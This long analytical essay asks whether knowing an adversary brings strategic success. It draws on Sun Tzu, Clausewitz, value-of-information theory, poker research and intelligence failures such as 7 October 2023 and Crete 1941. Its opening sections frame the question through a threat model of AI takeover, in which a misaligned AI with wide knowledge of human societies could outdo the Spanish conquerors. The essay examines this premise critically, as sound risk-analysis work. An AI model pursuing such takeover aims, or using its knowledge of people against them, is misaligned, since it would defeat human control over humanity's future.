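# Does Understanding an Adversary Better Lead to Strategic Success?

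## The claim that knowing an adversary brings victory

Adversary knowledge means true beliefs about an opponent's plans, capabilities, society or decision-making habits. Military writers have recommended it for more than two thousand years, and states pay for spies, satellites and codebreakers to get more of it. Historians of intelligence tend to conclude, with qualifications, that more of it does not reliably produce victory. Whether it does also matters to an argument about artificial intelligence.

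The argument concerns AI takeover, a possible future in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It starts from the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, which Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses to argue that a small force can beat a large society while knowing little about it. An AI system that had learned from much of what people have written would know far more about its opponents than Cortés knew about the Aztecs. So the comparison with the conquerors, which is alarming enough already, may understate the danger. In steps:

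1. In the sixteenth century small forces, with advantages in technology and cunning that were real but not enormous, defeated far larger societies.
2. Those forces knew very little about their targets when they began.
3. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) would begin with far more knowledge of human societies.
4. More knowledge of a target gives an attacker a substantially better chance of defeating it. *This is the premise under test.*
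5. So the conquests, as a guide to what such an AI could do, understate the danger.

Premise 4 is in tension with premise 2, although it sounds like common sense and is easy to accept. If the conquerors could win while knowing almost nothing about their adversaries, then perhaps ignorance did not hinder them much, and knowing more would not have helped them much. The argument works only if their ignorance did hinder them and they won anyway.

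### Four kinds of knowledge and two kinds of success

"Knowing the enemy" covers at least three kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of plans means knowing what the opponent intends to do, where and when. It can be very valuable, but it goes out of date quickly because the opponent can change the plan. Knowledge of capabilities covers numbers, weapons, reserves and money. Knowledge of society covers who holds power, who resents whom, what people believe and what they will put up with. It goes out of date slowly, and much of it is available in libraries.

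The fourth kind is knowledge of how a particular commander or government tends to make decisions. Lionel Giles retells a case from 341 BC in the notes to his 1910 translation of the ancient Chinese treatise on war ascribed to the general Sun Tzu. Sun Pin, an adviser with the army of Ch'i, knew that the enemy general P'ang Chüan thought the men of Ch'i were cowards and would readily believe they were deserting. He therefore had his army light 100,000 fires on its first night in enemy territory, 50,000 on the second and 20,000 on the third. P'ang Chüan concluded that more than half of the men had deserted, hurried after the rest, and ran into an ambush of archers in a narrow pass.

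The four kinds of knowledge matter for premise 3. An AI system that had learned from public text would know a lot about society and how people in general decide. Secret plans and the current state of an army's reserves are mostly absent from public text, so the AI would have to steal or infer them. It could therefore know humanity very well in one sense and still lack the information that decided a given fight.

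Success, too, can be tactical or strategic. Tactical success means winning a particular fight, raid or exchange, while strategic success means achieving the aim for which the conflict was fought. Giles recalls how the Roman dictator Fabius trapped Hannibal among mountains, and how Hannibal sent some 2,000 oxen up towards the passes at night with burning twigs tied to their horns. The moving lights alarmed the Roman guards, who left their posts, and Hannibal's army escaped. The trick was a tactical success, but Carthage lost the war.

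Writers on intelligence often shift between the two levels. The military historian John Keegan drew his cases in *Intelligence in War* (2003) mainly from campaigns and battles, such as Nelson's chase of the French fleet and the fight against German submarines. In a review of the book, Warner objects that this leaves out strategic intelligence, the knowledge that national leaders use when they set objectives and try to influence foreign powers. The objection is a good one, because showing that foreknowledge rarely decides battles does not show that it rarely decides wars, and the reverse inference fails as well. A takeover is a strategic success by definition, so evidence about raids and single exchanges bears on it only indirectly.

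### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The claim that knowing an adversary brings victory can mean three things. The first is that this knowledge is necessary for victory. A single side that won without it is enough to refute this, and if premise 2 is right, the conquerors of Mexico and Peru are examples. The second is that the knowledge is sufficient for victory, which a single well-informed loser refutes. The third is that it raises the chance of victory. No single case can refute this last claim, because a side can have better odds and still lose.

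Premise 4 is a version of the third claim, with "substantially" added to specify the size of the effect. Much of the debate over intelligence in war concerns the other two claims. Keegan denies sufficiency, concluding, as Warner quotes him, that intelligence "however good, is not necessarily the means to victory" and that in the end force counts. Warner replies that hardly anyone ever claimed intelligence was sufficient, and points to the intelligence historian David Kahn, who had already called it "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. Keegan allows that intelligence can help, but premise 4 depends on how much it helps, and a denial of sufficiency leaves that open.

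The Battle of Midway in 1942 shows how easily the claims are confused. American codebreaking let the US Navy meet a Japanese fleet that it would otherwise have missed. Yet the Japanese destroyed the first five American squadrons, and the dive-bombers that then wrecked three carriers in five minutes had got lost and found the fleet by accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *007 is cool, but overrated*, a review of Keegan's book, concludes that intelligence brought about the battle but had nothing to do with its outcome. The second part of that conclusion goes too far. Knowledge was plainly not sufficient for victory, but without it no dive-bombers would have been close enough to find the fleet.

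### Sun Tzu and Clausewitz

The most famous sentence on the subject comes from *Sun Tzu on the Art of War*, Giles's translation, in which Sun Tzu says that whoever knows the enemy and himself "need not fear the result of a hundred battles". Samuel Griffith's 1963 version, as given on the quotation site WIST, is closer to the Chinese, whose key word, 殆, means peril: "in a hundred battles you will not be in peril". This is a weaker claim than the promise of a hundred victories that readers often find in the sentence, because a general can stay out of peril without winning, for instance by declining to fight. Elsewhere Sun Tzu says that a good fighter can secure himself against defeat but cannot make certain of defeating the enemy, and that one may know how to conquer without being able to do it.

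The text is not perfectly consistent on this. The saying appears again in the chapter on terrain, where Giles translates it as "your victory will not stand in doubt". The Chinese uses the same word for peril, now with victory as its subject. This one passage supports the reading that Sun Tzu promises victory, though even here he says the victory is complete only with knowledge of "Heaven" and "Earth", roughly season and ground.

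Sun Tzu's saying gives self-knowledge as much weight as knowledge of the enemy. It holds that a general who knows both sides is out of danger, one who knows only himself loses as often as he wins, and one who knows neither loses every time. The commentator Li Ch'üan illustrates the second case with Fu Chien, ruler of Ch'in, who marched against the Chin emperor in AD 383. Warned about the quality of the men he would face, Fu Chien boasted that his million soldiers could dam the Yangtze by throwing in their whips. The enemy routed him at the Fei River.

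The saying leaves out a fourth combination, a general who knows the enemy but not himself. This combination is the closest to Premise 4, in which knowledge of the target increases and everything else stays the same. Sun Tzu addresses it in the terrain chapter, where he says that a commander who sees that the enemy is open to attack, but fails to see that his own men are unfit to attack, has gone "only halfway towards victory". He says the same of a commander who judges both armies correctly but misjudges the ground.

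Sun Tzu thought victory depended mainly on advantages other than knowledge. He forecasts the winner from seven comparisons: which ruler has his people behind him, which general is abler, whom weather and ground favour, whose discipline is stricter, whose army is stronger, whose men are better trained, and who rewards and punishes more consistently. A general needs knowledge to make these comparisons, but he needs advantages such as training and numbers to come out ahead in them. Sun Tzu says that a small force may fight obstinately, but the larger one will capture it in the end. These claims are all maxims, and the commentators chose their anecdotes to fit them.

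*On War*, the unfinished treatise by Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought Napoleon, raises a different doubt. It defines information as all the knowledge one side has of the enemy and his country, and calls it the foundation of every plan, but warns that it is unreliable. Much of what reaches a commander is contradictory, more is false, and most is doubtful. Fear makes this worse, because frightened men believe bad news and exaggerate it as they pass it on. Contradictory reports at least prompt an officer to check them. It is more dangerous when false reports support one another and the commander has to act before he can find out that they are all wrong.

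Rosello (1991), himself a military intelligence officer, argues in *Clausewitz's Contempt for Intelligence* that Clausewitz based his distrust of intelligence on unrepresentative experience. His introduction to Napoleonic battle was the Prussian disaster at Auerstadt in 1806, where the reports were muddled and he ended up a prisoner. Napoleon kept shifting divisions and brigades between his larger formations, so whatever his enemies learned was out of date by the time they had made sense of it. Napoleon himself was comparatively well informed. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss theorist who served under him, took a more favourable view of intelligence. He advised generals to use many sources, to rely fully on none, and to prepare several courses of action based on probable guesses. Rosello also notes that Clausewitz's word, *Nachrichten*, can mean raw reports or news. The well-known modern English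 translation, "most intelligence is false", makes him seem to condemn the sifted product of a trained staff, which he had probably never seen.

The point about the word seems right, but the warning about reports that agree with each other still holds, because a trained staff can also fall for a consistent picture. Clausewitz and Sun Tzu also disagree less than their reputations suggest, since Sun Tzu writes about the value of true knowledge, while Clausewitz writes about how seldom a commander has it and how hard it is for him to tell when he does.

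### From information to victory

Between a fact about the enemy and a victory over him stand several steps, and people can fail at each. Keegan distinguished five stages, which a reviewer of *Intelligence in War* lists as acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. A slightly different chain suits the question of victory better:

1. Someone collects the information, and it is true.
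2. The people who decide believe it.
3. They turn it into a decision that differs from what they would have done anyway.
4. They have sufficient means to carry the decision out.
5. The advantage survives the opponent's reply.

The fourth link is Sun Tzu's remark about knowing how to conquer without being able to do it. The fifth is included because the adversary also thinks. When the first Han emperor planned to crush the Hsiung-nu, a nomadic people on his northern frontier, he sent spies to observe them. The Hsiung-nu found out and hid their fit men and well-fed horses, so the spies honestly reported infirm soldiers and starved cattle and urged an attack. One adviser, Lou Ching, objected that a state about to go to war normally shows off its strength, and that so much weakness looked like a trick. The emperor overruled him, attacked, and was surrounded. The first link had failed without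 anyone noticing, and the second failed when the emperor rejected Lou Ching's correction.

In a chain like this, the binding constraint is the link whose improvement would most raise the chance of success, given the state of the others. A driver with a detailed map and an empty tank gains nothing from a better map until she fills the tank. After that, if she is driving around an unfamiliar city, a better map may be what she needs most.

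Better knowledge of an adversary can improve a side's chances much less than better means, as an invented example shows. Suppose that four of the five links each hold nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, and that the side has sufficient means only three times in ten. Its chance of winning by this route is then about 20 per cent. Making collection perfect, a gain of ten percentage points on that link, raises the chance to 22 per cent, while raising means by the same ten points brings it to 26 per cent. These figures exclude wins by luck or sheer strength, which do not depend on the chain. So premise 4 could be true for a strong and ignorant attacker and close to false for a weak and well-informed one. Knowing how much a misaligned AI had read would not settle which of these it would resemble.

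### What the evidence can show

Different evidence suits different versions of the claim. Decision and game theorists can prove when information about an opponent has value, but not how often real conflicts meet those conditions. A historian with a well-documented case, such as the Hamas attack of October 2023, whose outline Israeli intelligence had obtained beforehand, can trace which step between knowledge and victory failed. One such case can refute the claim that knowledge is necessary or sufficient for victory, but it is almost no use for estimating the size of the benefit. Evaluators of the Human Terrain System, a US Army programme that attached social scientists to combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan, could study a deliberate attempt to supply knowledge of society, but could not rerun the same tour without it. Statisticians can compare many districts and estimate how much knowledge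 helped, though they usually rely on counts of attacks, which measure tactical results. Experimenters can assign knowledge at random, which is the cleanest test of whether it helps, but they do so in games and conversations where the stakes are far lower than in war.

Case studies also carry a risk of selection bias. Rosello complains that writers on intelligence always cite the same disasters: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944, the Chinese attack from across the Yalu in 1950, and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. He is confident that the recorded successes would outnumber them, though he offers no count. He is surely right that the list is a selected sample. After a disaster, investigators open the files and find the warning that somebody ignored. When a government heeds a warning, the attack may never come, and nobody writes about it. The commentator Tu Mu similarly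 observed that generals who win before the danger is visible get no credit for wisdom.

Even taken at face value, the famous failures are mostly evidence about the opening attack. Japan and Germany both lost the war despite achieving two of the most complete surprises on Rosello's list.

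## What decision theory and game theory say about the value of knowing an opponent

Decision theory deals with one person choosing under uncertainty, and game theory with choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both, an expected result is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability. The value of information is the expected result with the information minus the expected result without it. Premise 4 is in effect the claim that this value is large for an attacker who learns about a target.

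### The lone decision-maker

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof that free information cannot lower the expected result of a decision-maker who uses it correctly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the idea in two earlier works, a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

The proof is short. Suppose that a commander has to pick one of several actions and can first read a report, which might turn out to contain any of several messages. Write *P(k)* for the probability that the message is *k*, and *U(a|k)* for the expected result of action *a* if it is. Then

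$$\max_a \sum_k P(k)\,U(a \mid k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(k)\,\max_a U(a \mid k)$$

On the left she commits to one action before reading, and on the right she reads first and picks the best action for each message. The right side cannot be smaller, because after reading she can still do what she would have done anyway. It is larger only if at least one possible message would change her decision for the better. Even a true and secret report has no value to her if she would do the same thing whatever it said.

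David Blackwell had proved a related result in 1953 about comparing sources of information. As *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) restates it, one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the first. Suppose a spy names the right one of two targets 90 per cent of the time. If an officer reversed a random quarter of his reports, they would be right 70 per cent of the time, so nobody should ever prefer a spy who is right only 70 per cent of the time.

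In most pairs of sources, neither is a noisy version of the other. For example, whether a library of books about a country is worth more than its army's orders for tomorrow depends on the decision. Premise 3 only compares totals, so it doesn't settle which source is worth more.

Good's proof also rests on assumptions that may not hold in conflict. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. The most important assumption here is that observing something does not change it. A reconnaissance flight can violate this assumption, since the enemy may see the aircraft and move. Wheeler gives the usual defence, that supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. It makes little difference to a commander whether the theorem failed or the flight had a hidden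 cost. Ponssard (1976), in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, saw a main difference between competitors and nature in the fact that competitors may change what they do because someone has gathered information.

### One force and two sites

Suppose a defender has one force and two sites to protect, and an attacker will strike one of them. The force stops the attack with probability *r* if it is at the right site, and otherwise the attack succeeds. A defender who guesses is right half the time, and so stops the attack with probability *r*/2. One who knows the target stops it with probability *r*, so the value of knowing the target is *r*/2.

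| Chance of stopping the attack | Guessing the site | Knowing the site |
|---|---|---|
| Weak force (*r* = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Strong force (*r* = 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Knowledge adds 0.45 to the strong force's chance of success and 0.05 to the weak force's. Strengthening the weak force to 0.9 and leaving it to guess adds 0.40. Knowledge doubles the chance of success for both forces, but the weak force's chance was so small that it remains small when doubled. The defence of Crete in 1941, which failed although the commander had the German plan, was arguably a real case of low *r*.

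Knowledge and strength multiply each other here, so each is worth more to a side that already has the other. Which one a weak force gains more from improving depends on the number of sites. With two sites, it gains more from strength. With ten, the same weak force succeeds one time in a hundred if it guesses. Knowing the target raises that to 0.10, while strengthening the force to 0.9 without knowledge raises it to 0.09, so knowledge helps slightly more. The American codebreakers before Midway were helping to find a fleet in an ocean, which is much closer to the ten-site case than to the two-site case.

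The value of a stolen plan also depends on what the defender already knows. If everyone knows that the attacker strikes the first site 80 per cent of the time, a defender who always waits there succeeds with probability 0.8*r*, and a stolen copy of the plan can add at most 0.2*r*. General knowledge of an opponent's habits can thus provide much of the benefit of espionage. But the attacker may notice that the force is always at the first site.

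The attacker may also leak a false plan. Suppose the plan the defender obtains is false with probability *d*, and she always believes it. She succeeds with probability *r*(1−*d*), which is worse than guessing once *d* exceeds one half. With a strong force and *d* = 0.6, she stops the attack 36 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent if she had tossed a coin.

This does not contradict Good, because she is misusing her information by treating a source that is right 40 per cent of the time as if it were always right. If she knew its record, she would go to the site the plan did *not* name and would succeed 54 per cent of the time. An attacker who expected this would do best to make exactly half his leaks false, which would leave her no better off than guessing. A deceiver can therefore always destroy the value of a source he controls, but he can make that value negative only if his opponent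 misjudges how reliable the source is.

### Why information is safe in a zero-sum game

The two-site example is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. The defender's equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin, which gives her *r*/2 whatever the attacker does, even if he knows about the coin.

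Now suppose she learns something about the attack, and the attacker finds out that she has. If she suspects that he is exploiting her information, she can ignore it, toss the coin and collect *r*/2 as before, so her guaranteed result cannot have fallen. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that more information cannot hurt a player in a very general class of zero-sum games, extending a theorem by Marcin Pęski that covers games with finitely many possibilities. Pęski's theorem also shows that a change in who knows what helps a player in every such game exactly when it sharpens her own information, as espionage does, blurs her opponent's, as camouflage does, or does both.

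Even where extra knowledge never hurts, repeating the game can erase its benefit. Suppose a raider knows which of two vaults holds money and a guard does not. The guard can watch one vault a night, and the raid succeeds if the raider goes to the full vault while the guard is at the empty one. On a single night, the informed raider succeeds half the time, while a raider who had to guess would succeed a quarter of the time. But if the owner refills the same vault every day and the guard sees where the raider goes each night, though not what he takes, a raider who keeps going to the full vault reveals which one it is, and the guard stays there. Over a very long series of nights, the best average the raider can guarantee is a quarter, the same as if he had known nothing, and he gets it by choosing his vault at random.

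A player who uses private information reveals it to the opponent. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested this problem in a laboratory, using repeated zero-sum games. Having the information never left players worse off, but it was worth less the more times the game was repeated. A state that has broken an enemy's cipher faces the same problem whenever it acts on a message that it could only have read by breaking the cipher.

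### The cost of being known to be informed

Few wars are purely zero-sum. Both sides usually lose something by fighting, and there is often a settlement both would prefer to a ruinous war. Once the players share some interests, the argument about the coin no longer holds, because a player who ignores her information may still be harmed by what her opponent does because he believes she has it.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game that they credit to Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 announces a guess at the colour, and Player 2 hears it before announcing her own. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, whoever is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither knows the colour, Player 2 does best to name the colour Player 1 didn't, and each expects $3. When both know the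 colour, both name it and each receives $2, which is $1 less than they expected without the information.

Changing who is informed, and who knows about it, separates the effects:

- Suppose that Player 1 alone has seen the card and Player 2 does not suspect it. He names the true colour, she contradicts him as usual, and he gets $6.
- If she knows that he has seen it, she copies him, and he gets $2. Seeing the card is worth $3 to him in secret and costs him $1 in the open.
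- If Player 2 is the one who has seen it, and Player 1 knows this, she expects $4. She moves last, so she never has to reveal what she knows in time for him to use it.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, imagine a "maven" who is not a player but has information that the players need. They ask which outcomes the maven could bring about just by choosing what to tell the players, and they use the set of those outcomes to measure the maven's power to manipulate the game. Knowledge can evidently give power to someone outside the conflict, provided that the players listen.

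Information can also hurt a player when an opponent can visibly commit to a move. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and each would most like the other to swerve. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash. The tactic would not work on a driver who could not see her do it, at least if everyone knew that he could not see. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use this kind of first-mover advantage as their standard example of a player hurt by seeing more. They then prove that generically every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. This shows that information can hurt, but not that it hurts often or by much.

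In a 1971 article on the private and social value of information, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described how information can harm people even when they are not adversaries. Two farmers who do not know whose field hail will hit can insure each other. If a perfect forecast reaches them before they sign, the farmer whose field will be spared has no reason to agree, and both lose the protection they would have wanted before the forecast.

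In practice, what matters to an attacker is mainly whether the target knows what the attacker knows. The theft of plans can stay secret for a while, but anyone can guess that a system trained on published books has the knowledge in them, and can plan on that assumption.

### Exploiting a prediction

Knowing how an opponent tends to decide is riskier to use than knowing a fact about a site or a card, because the opponent can stop behaving that way. In matching pennies, the simplest illustration, two players each show a coin, and the matcher wins 1 if the faces agree and loses 1 if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by tossing the coin fairly.

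Suppose the matcher notices her opponent showing heads 60 per cent of the time. Her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff, is to show heads always, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. If the opponent switches to tails, she loses 1 a round until she notices. One such loss cancels the gain from five rounds, so always showing heads has a positive expected payoff only if the chance that he has switched is below one in six. She can hedge by showing heads three times in four, but this halves both her expected gain, to 0.1, and her expected loss if he has switched, to 0.5, so the ratio of gain to loss stays the same.

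Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the same risk in two-player limit Texas Hold'em poker. They typically watched a poker program play five million hands, built a statistical model of its decisions, and computed an approximate best response to the model. They scored the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. The best response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 but lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701. An approximate equilibrium strategy, which used no knowledge of any opponent, beat A60 by only 93 but lost to none of the programs.

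Even small errors in the model of the opponent reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had let the equilibrium calculation run. When the response tuned to one played against the other, it won about 30 per cent less than the response tuned to that opponent.

Johanson and colleagues propose a remedy called the restricted Nash response. They assume that the opponent follows the model on a fraction *p* of hands and may do anything on the rest, then compute an equilibrium of that altered game. This gives the ordinary equilibrium when *p* is zero and the pure best response when *p* is one. They prove that no other strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss does better against the model. They set *p* to keep the worst-case loss near 100 on their scale. The new response to A60 won 582 against it, about a quarter of what the pure best response won but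 six times what the equilibrium strategy won. Against the other seven programs, its results ranged from a loss of 45 to a win of 63.

In poker, giving up the last part of the possible profit from exploiting an opponent removed most of the danger of being exploited in return. This is presumably because a hand contains many decisions, and a player can punish some mistakes without exposing herself much. In matching pennies, each additional bit of profit adds the same amount of exposure. It is hard to say which game war resembles more, and generals never have as much evidence about an enemy as five million hands of poker provide about a player.

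A stricter standard is safe opponent exploitation, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define as trying to exploit an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game, the result that equilibrium play would secure. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, showed that this is possible in some repeated games. Roughly, a player may risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given her. This requires the opponent to make mistakes that lose even against equilibrium play, such as folding an unbeatable poker hand, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. Matching pennies has no gifts because a fair coin earns zero against every strategy, so even an opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time cannot be exploited safely.

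Jeary and Turrini add that the existing methods work in small games whose equilibrium is already known. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, even strong programs only approximate the equilibrium, using a simplified version of the game. The problem remains in games that are not zero-sum. For these games, Damer and Gini propose a method in which a player weighs her confidence in a prediction against the worst loss she will tolerate.

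### "She knows that I know"

When an attacker is also trying to predict the defender, the defender needs to think exactly one step ahead of him. Suppose that the attacker in the two-site example has mostly struck the first site. A defender who only extrapolates from this guards the first site. One who thinks the attacker expects that guards the second, and one who thinks the attacker expects the move to the second returns to the first. With two sites, thinking two steps further therefore leads to the same choice as extrapolating. A defender who overestimates how far ahead a simple attacker thinks will guard the wrong site.

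Psychologists call the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends "theory of mind", and they divide it into orders. A zero-order player looks only at past behaviour. A first-order player considers what her opponent believes, and a second-order player considers what he believes about her beliefs. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had computer agents of different orders compete in four games, including rock-paper-scissors and a bidding game. The agents played repeatedly and learned which order of reasoning best predicted the opponent, so a higher-order agent could switch to a simpler model when that worked better.

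In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents with less theory of mind. Moving to third order added much less of an advantage. These were simulated agents playing for points, and the higher-order agents were built to represent the kind of reasoning their opponents used. A commander or a machine facing real people could not count on that. Language models playing hide-and-seek face a similar problem, since they also have to outguess an opponent. No level of reasoning helps against an opponent who chooses at random.

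### How large the value is

The inequality behind Good's theorem holds whether a report adds 0.45 to a defender's chances or nothing. To find out how much it adds, one would need to know how strong the force was, how many real options the enemy had, how much of his choice was already predictable, how often he planted lies, and how quickly he noticed that someone was reading him. In the examples above, those quantities were stipulated or could be computed from the rules. Commanders are not given them, and historians often disagree about them long after the war.

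More knowledge would have helped Cortés little if he had few workable options and a large advantage in arms, but a lot if he had many options and most of them led to disaster. Every theorem in this area is consistent with both accounts of his situation.

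## Case studies of states that held the enemy's plan

A state seldom obtains its enemy's actual plan or a way into the enemy's organisation. When it does and still fails, historians can look for what went wrong after it got the information. Israel had Hamas's plan before the October 2023 attack but was still surprised. The British had the German plan for Crete in 1941 but lost the island. The United States at Midway in 1942 and Israel against Hezbollah in September 2024 used their knowledge to do enormous damage.

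### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. That November, Bergman and Goldman reported in *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago* that Israeli officials had held the plan for more than a year. The document, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall, was about 40 pages long and gave no date for the attack. Hamas closely followed the plan, which called for a barrage of rockets first, drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider to overrun bases and towns.

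Hardly anyone with authority believed that Hamas would carry out the plan. Officers in the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, wrote that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully adopted it. Experts judged that Hamas was not capable of an attack on that scale. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that most senior officers took the document for a framework for building up forces, and that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise resembling the plan, but a colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed her warning.

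The army therefore prepared for less than a fiftieth of the force described in a plan it already had. The plan called for 4,000 attackers, according to army investigations reported by Israel National News. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* puts Southern Command's worst case at about 70, coming through two places, while Ynet gives several dozen, coming through six to eight. Counts of those who actually crossed range from about 5,000 to 5,600. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that investigators counted 114 breaches in the fence and 3,889 rockets. Israel had built the fence to control mass protests and stop small infiltrations, but commanders trusted it enough to thin out the troops behind it.

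Some of the people who most needed the document never saw it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall about two weeks into the war, though he had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command. Israel had found an earlier, more conceptual version in 2018, but some of the senior officers who read the detailed 2022 version did not know that. Sources told Ynet that if those officers had known Hamas had been developing the idea for five or six years, Southern Command might have asked for more troops and got them.

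One general did draw the right conclusion for a while. On 27 July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall, but nobody carried out the order. Zitun reports that Finkelman also worked out how Hamas might achieve surprise: roughly, Israel would have to mistake Hamas's preparations for an exercise or for a response to fear of an Israeli attack. By October 2023 he headed Southern Command, and in a telephone consultation at 3 a.m. on the day of the attack he reportedly made both mistakes.

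The warning that night came from 45 Israeli SIM cards, which Hamas operatives in Gaza switched on gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, noticed the cards. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), citing the agency's inquiry, reports that its agents discounted them because a similar number had been switched on at the same time the year before. At 3:03 a.m. the agency told the other security branches that the activity, with other signs, could point to an offensive. It later sent a team south, but the team was far too small for the attack that began at 6:29 a.m.

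The agents' reasoning seemed sensible, since a sign that also appears in quiet years is weak evidence of war. But Zitun writes that Hamas first meant to attack during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, about a year before it did. If so, the "normal" activity the agents used for comparison may have been preparation for the same attack. This is a guess, and Ynet dates the 2022 near-miss to the spring instead.

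The army published its inquiry in February 2025 and the Shin Bet followed in March. The army admitted to a decades-long "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to a summary quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Its intelligence officers had believed that Hamas was pragmatic, that it wanted quiet so it could govern, and that deterrence was working, and Hamas deliberately encouraged these beliefs. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* reports that the investigators also found a decline in familiarity with the enemy's culture, religion, language and history. The Shin Bet added that it had few human sources in Gaza, and it put part of the blame on the government's policy of buying calm. Both agencies were investigating themselves and had reason to spread the blame,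 as did Netanyahu, whose office replied that the Shin Bet's chief should have woken him.

Later reviews have shifted the blame further from intelligence collection. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman re-examined the army's inquiries and found in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from any lack of information, "quite the opposite" (quoted in Lappin, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). Another retired general, Roni Numa, leads a team investigating only Jericho Wall. He told reporters in July 2026 that "we failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas" (Israel National News). According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, the team's preliminary view is that the error lay in interpretation and lasted through three chiefs of staff.

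By October 2026 Numa had still not published. A former head of one of the army's inquiry teams complained in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* that the committee was withholding its findings for political reasons, but he gave no evidence of the motive. Israel had no independent inquiry either, although Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that a bill to create one passed a preliminary vote in November by 65 to 50. A 2025 army investigation claimed that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack. That finding already looks wrong. In October 2026, at a ceremony Fabian describes in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military*, the chief of staff gave a certificate of appreciation to a member of Unit 8200, known only as "Vav", who had warned that Hamas had a clear plan to attack.

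The chain failed at belief. Israel had Hamas's plan, but its officers trusted a false picture of how Hamas's leaders made decisions more than they trusted the plan. If adversary knowledge means true beliefs, the officers who decided did not have it. So the case refutes the idea that possessing a plan is enough, but it is hardly evidence against the claim that knowing the enemy is enough. It even gives some support to the idea behind premise 4, at least for a strong side, because Israel had ample forces elsewhere, and officials privately conceded to Bergman and Goldman that reinforcements could have blunted the attack or possibly prevented it.

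Hamas also ignored good knowledge of its adversary. Raad Saad, who turned the idea into an operational plan, opposed using it, according to Ynet. He predicted that Israel's response would devastate Gaza, which it did, and cause Hamas to collapse. Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, the leaders behind the attack, removed him from his post.

Israel had made a similar mistake fifty years earlier. In 1973 its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could hit Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. A well-placed Egyptian source warned the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the night before both countries attacked, which was too late for a full mobilisation. According to the Lowy Institute's *Israel may have known about Hamas' plan to attack a year ago*, the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that leaders had the information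 they needed but failed to draw the right conclusions. The 2025 investigators thought the 2023 surprise was worse, because in 1973 leaders at least argued about calling up the reserves. Israel recovered and ended the war with troops across the Suez Canal. Egypt later regained the Sinai by treaty, which was much of what it had fought for.

### Crete, 1941

Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general in charge of Crete, did believe his intelligence. He received summaries of German air force messages that British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had decrypted. From these he learned that paratroopers would land at the airfields of Maleme, Rethymno and Heraklion, and roughly when. He had about 40,000 British, Commonwealth and Greek troops, and the Germans attacked on 20 May with some 22,000 men. Within two weeks the Royal Navy had evacuated part of the garrison and the Germans had captured most of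 the rest.

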